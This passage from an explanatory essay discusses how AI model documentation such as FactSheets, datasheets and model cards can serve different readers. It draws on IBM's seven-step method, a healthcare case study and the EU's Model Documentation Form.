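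*AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) proposes, as a partial solution, that the developer or an accredited third party digitally sign important entries such as the model version, the test results and a fingerprint of the dataset. A signature lets a reader confirm who vouched for a figure and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the test was fair, so the proposal also allows for audits and spot checks.

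Audits need good documentation too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that public reporting on third-party audits of leading AI companies was inconsistent. Companies mostly publish the results in system cards, their reports on new models. These often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and include little about their methods, so readers can't tell what the checks covered.

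## Writing for readers with different needs

Even accurate, well-tested facts are of little use to readers who can't understand them or need different ones. The producers in the 2019 study often struggled to write for potential readers because, Hind and colleagues report, they did not know what information those readers would need. A tester and a regulator bring different knowledge to a FactSheet and use it for different tasks. A developer who puts a model in a public catalogue may never find out who chose it or for what. In the writing exercises, the researchers did name an audience, the users of a model marketplace, but that group could include almost anyone.

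### What insiders leave out

People who know a model well find it harder to notice what readers new to it would need. A BLEU score, for example, is useful to researchers who compare translation models. But a hospital manager who wants to translate discharge letters would need to know more, such as what counts as a good score and whether the model translates drug names correctly.

Researchers outside IBM found similar omissions. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 people at a large technology company in the summer of 2020. They also asked participants to answer the 51 questions from *Datasheets for Datasets* about a dataset they had recently used, and gave them a finished example. Participants mostly judged a question by whether they needed the answer themselves,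 and many did not define their terms or explain their tools. One said their team had never thought of documenting a dataset so that outsiders could understand it without asking.

Some participants were unsure how much detail to give, and others assumed that one line was enough. One participant answered only "Yes" when asked whether the team would keep older versions of the dataset available and, if so, how. Of the 11 datasheets that Heger and colleagues analysed, only one had consistently detailed answers, and its author had spent five or six hours on the exercise.

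The exercise was artificial. Participants got the full list of questions at once, and 10 of the 14 chose datasets that grow continuously, which the questions don't suit. Some of the short answers may therefore reflect a lack of time or a poor match between the questions and the dataset.

### Two fields with known readers

Hind and colleagues found two exceptions to the uncertainty about who would read the documentation. The first was in human resources, where they interviewed someone who oversaw the yearly update of models for staff retention and salary recommendations. A known group of reviewers, representing particular business units and regions, had to approve the models. The regions mattered because labour law varies considerably between them.

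Experts in financial services told Hind et al. that teams who had not built the models often wrote the documentation. It ran to about 100 pages and was written for known regulators with known criteria. Knowing the reader lets writers check a draft against what the reader will look for, but it doesn't make the documentation short or easy to produce.

Those criteria can change. In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). One of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, wrote that generative and agentic AI models are "not within the scope of this guidance", American Banker reported. Banks therefore have less official guidance for documenting a chatbot than for documenting a credit-scoring model.

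### Comparing models

Many participants in the 2019 study wanted to compare models. That requires uniform facts, which are hard to get because developers use the measures of their own field. A translation model gets a BLEU score, while an object detector gets a mean average precision score, which reflects how well it locates and names objects. If a form forced both into a single "accuracy" figure, readers could wrongly assume the numbers were comparable.

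Within a field the conflict is milder, but two teams can still test on different data or define fairness differently. Hind and colleagues suggest giving producers examples to make their answers more consistent, and agreeing on a common structure for facts within an industry. An organisation could also set up its software to offer developers only a few approved metrics.

This would help most people who compare models, since few people have to choose between a translation model and an object detector. A risk officer who oversees both would still need some of the same facts about each, but these can be simple, such as the model's purpose, the date of its last test and whether anyone has checked it for bias.

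### One store, several documents

Hind and colleagues propose producing different documents for different readers from the shared repository of facts. Each fact would carry tags that the system uses to leave out anything a reader has no right to see. A template, meaning a set of questions and a layout for one kind of reader, would then determine which of the remaining facts appear and how.

In the bank example, the data scientist who deleted the column for years in current job would record the deletion and the reason for it only once. A template for testers would include both. A template for the manager of the loan business might leave them out and show how many approved customers had missed payments.

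In at least one case, different people needed the same fact at different levels of detail, but the idea of writing several versions was unpopular. Hind and colleagues suggest splitting such a fact into parts that a template can select separately, or using software to summarise long text. Language models can now produce these summaries easily, though somebody would still have to check them.

Someone also has to decide what information each kind of reader gets, and it is easy to guess wrong. Hind and colleagues suggest that a test team may not need the details of a model's training, but one of their interviewees, who tested models, wanted to know about the original data. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, write that the people who validate models "may need detailed information on data selection and cleaning". The five researchers who wrote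 that paper had also worked on the 2019 study.

### The seven-step method

Richards and colleagues recommend finding out by asking. A small team within the organisation leads the work, which has seven steps:

1. Interview potential consumers about their work, their expertise and the decisions they have to make.
2. Interview potential producers about what they know that others don't.
3. Write a template based on both sets of interviews.
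4. Fill it in as a trial, to find questions that don't work.
5. Have the actual producers complete it for a real model.
6. Have actual consumers go through the result item by item and point out what is missing, unnecessary or confusing.
7. Improve the template and create others for other readers and purposes.

The process can start small, with one person in each role and a 30-minute conversation. Richards and colleagues had already produced FactSheets for nearly two dozen models, on subjects from weather forecasting to crop yields, and concluded that "one size does not fit all". Similarly, the interview guide in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a paper by other researchers on how to report AI test results, includes a question about what readers are trying to decide.

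### One object detector, two readers

Richards and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that finds objects in photographs. IBM offered it in an open-source catalogue, where the expected reader is a developer looking for a component for a larger system. This developer can learn from the FactSheet that the model recognises 80 kinds of object, scores 21 for mean average precision, and does badly with poor lighting or objects that are partly cut off. The FactSheet also reports that even slight noise or blur reduced the stability of the model's output to about half.

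Suppose the developer builds the detector into a service for a city. Residents send in photos of damage, such as graffiti or broken glass, and the service uses the phone's location to send a repair crew. The city's ethics board has to decide whether the service is appropriate, so it needs a different document.

| Topic | Developer choosing from the catalogue | City ethics board |
|---|---|---|
| Model structure | Architecture, with links to papers | General class of model only |
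| Training and test data | Which datasets IBM used | Detailed distributions, to judge whether they resemble residents' photos |
| Personal data | No question | How the service handles data, and compliance with EU privacy law where it applies |
| Bias | Evidence of gender bias in related captioning models | Any possible unfairness, even without protected attributes in the training data |

The board might worry, for example, that damage is harder to detect on crowded streets. Suppose, to use invented figures, that residents photograph 100 broken windows in a crowded district and 100 in a quieter, richer one, and the service recognises 60 in the first and 90 in the second. The richer district would get 50% more repairs for the same amount of damage.

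No template could produce that comparison from the catalogue's records, because they contain no test of the detector on photos from different districts. The FactSheet records that domain shift, meaning performance on data unlike the training data, was not evaluated. A new kind of reader may therefore need new tests as well as a new selection of existing facts.

The example is fairly weak evidence for the method. The catalogue template has almost the same ten questions as the short form from the 2019 writing exercises, so talking to readers seems to have changed little here. The ethics board is imaginary. In *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, a 2021 version of the paper, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues suggest also involving the people a system affects, such as patients or job applicants. In the city, that would mean asking residents of the crowded district.

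### The healthcare case study

The main evidence from real readers comes from the healthcare case study by Piorkowski and colleagues, whose participants tried the method on four models. One, which was really a set of models, helped Medicaid fraud investigators find relevant passages in insurance policies. The others predicted the risk of death during a hospital stay, flagged possible surgical complications, and identified groups whose health would probably improve if their social conditions did. Six of the 16 interviewees produced FactSheets, and the other ten read them. Staff had finished only the FactSheets for the fraud and mortality models, so every reader judged one of those two.

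A data scientist working on the fraud models tried to save time by skipping the first step, which was to speak to potential readers. The team started filling in a FactSheet based on an example from IBM's website, realised that much of it was wrong for their readers, and rewrote "quite a lot of it". The other teams then spoke to readers first. This is only one team's account, but it may be the most useful evidence in the study because the same people tried both approaches on the same models.

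Talking to readers also added new topics to the template, such as regulatory requirements, the model's maturity and the technology needed to run it.

The ten readers gave the FactSheets high ratings for seven qualities, including completeness and choice of words. Nine found them better than the documentation they had used before. The tenth already knew the existing documents for the mortality model.

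Even so, seven of the ten named something missing. The product manager wanted prices and a list of existing deployments. The regulatory specialist asked what risks were known and what the organisation had done about them, and a researcher wanted more about where the data came from and how it was cleaned. A business analyst could not interpret the performance scores and asked, "What's a good range? What's a bad range?"

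Piorkowski and colleagues see these differences as further evidence against a single document for everyone. That is plausible, but the study had too few people in each role to separate the needs of the role from the preferences of the person. Readers in different roles also noticed some of the same gaps. Three readers wanted to know more about how the models differed from competitors' products, and two wanted to know what counted as a good score.

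The 6 to 24 hours is per producer, including meetings. Several people worked on each finished FactSheet, so the totals were higher, at 39 hours for the fraud models and 33 for the mortality model, excluding readers' time. Piorkowski and colleagues expect reusing a template to save a lot of work. However, the mortality team started from the fraud team's template, and its total was only six hours lower. Richards and colleagues (2021) also report a maximum of 24 hours, from three teams at IBM, with about half the time spent getting readers' feedback and revising. Neither paper names its teams, so the two accounts may overlap.

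The case study had no control group, such as a team that spent just as long filling in a standard form. The researchers were also judging their own method. The ratings show only that readers liked the documents, since nobody measured whether the documents helped them make better decisions.

### Real readers and imagined ones

In the 2020 experiment, writers who first answered questions about Carmen, the fictional reader, did no better than those who worked unaided. Yet half of the healthcare producers considered getting to know their readers the most important step in the method.

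One likely reason is that writers who imagine a reader have to rely on their own knowledge, which led them to omit things in the first place. Real readers can mention needs the writer has never heard of, and they can object to a draft. Some of the healthcare readers, for instance, wanted to copy the description of a model's purpose into material for customers, so the producers made it more concise. Thinking about which technical terms Carmen might not know would hardly have led to that change.

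Imagining a reader may still help if the writer bases that reader on real people. Data scientists in the three IBM teams first identified their readers and what those readers would use the documentation for. They told Richards and colleagues that having a persona or a specific person in mind made it easier to decide what to include.

The two studies can't show that real readers caused the improvement, because too much else varied. The healthcare staff had far longer than the writers in the 2020 experiment, could revise their work, and were writing for people who might use it. Those readers also gave their own opinions, whereas experts did the scoring in 2020. Extra time and a real purpose might explain the entire improvement. A fairer test would give two groups the same model, form and amount of time, and let only one group show its drafts to readers.

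### A standard form with room for additions

Interviewing readers is practical only if the writer can reach them. Someone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can't interview the strangers who will download it, so a standard form is the obvious choice. A standard form also helps readers. One participant in Heger and colleagues' study welcomed a company-wide standard because it would show them exactly where to look in another team's datasheet. Toma and colleagues, who describe the seven-step method as manual, chose a common format for their generated model cards because they wanted an approach that more people could adopt.

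A standard form can also reflect readers' needs without anyone interviewing them. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß (2025) compiled topics for a revised card from 26 guidelines on ethics and AI and from existing frameworks and model cards. This approach makes sense when readers mainly want to know whether a system complies with written rules, but it would not have revealed that the healthcare staff needed text for customers.

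Piorkowski and colleagues partly accept the case for a standard. They found that some facts, such as a model's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, were as relevant in healthcare as in the other fields where people had used FactSheets. They therefore expect organisations to share a common core of facts and add to it, as the healthcare staff did with an entry on the groups of patients a model covers. Readers would start with a short summary that is much the same for every model and find more specialised information below it.

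The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* serves different readers with a single list. It accompanies a code of practice that makers of general-purpose AI models can sign. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build the model into their own systems. Some facts appear at two levels of detail, much as Hind and colleagues proposed. The AI Office can request a model's number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while the other readers get only a range, such as 50 to 100 billion.

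People can still disagree about which readers should get which information. The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* objected that companies building on a model would not receive several items, including its architecture and energy use. Under the Commission's form, these companies do receive a general description of the architecture, but only the authorities receive the figures on energy use.
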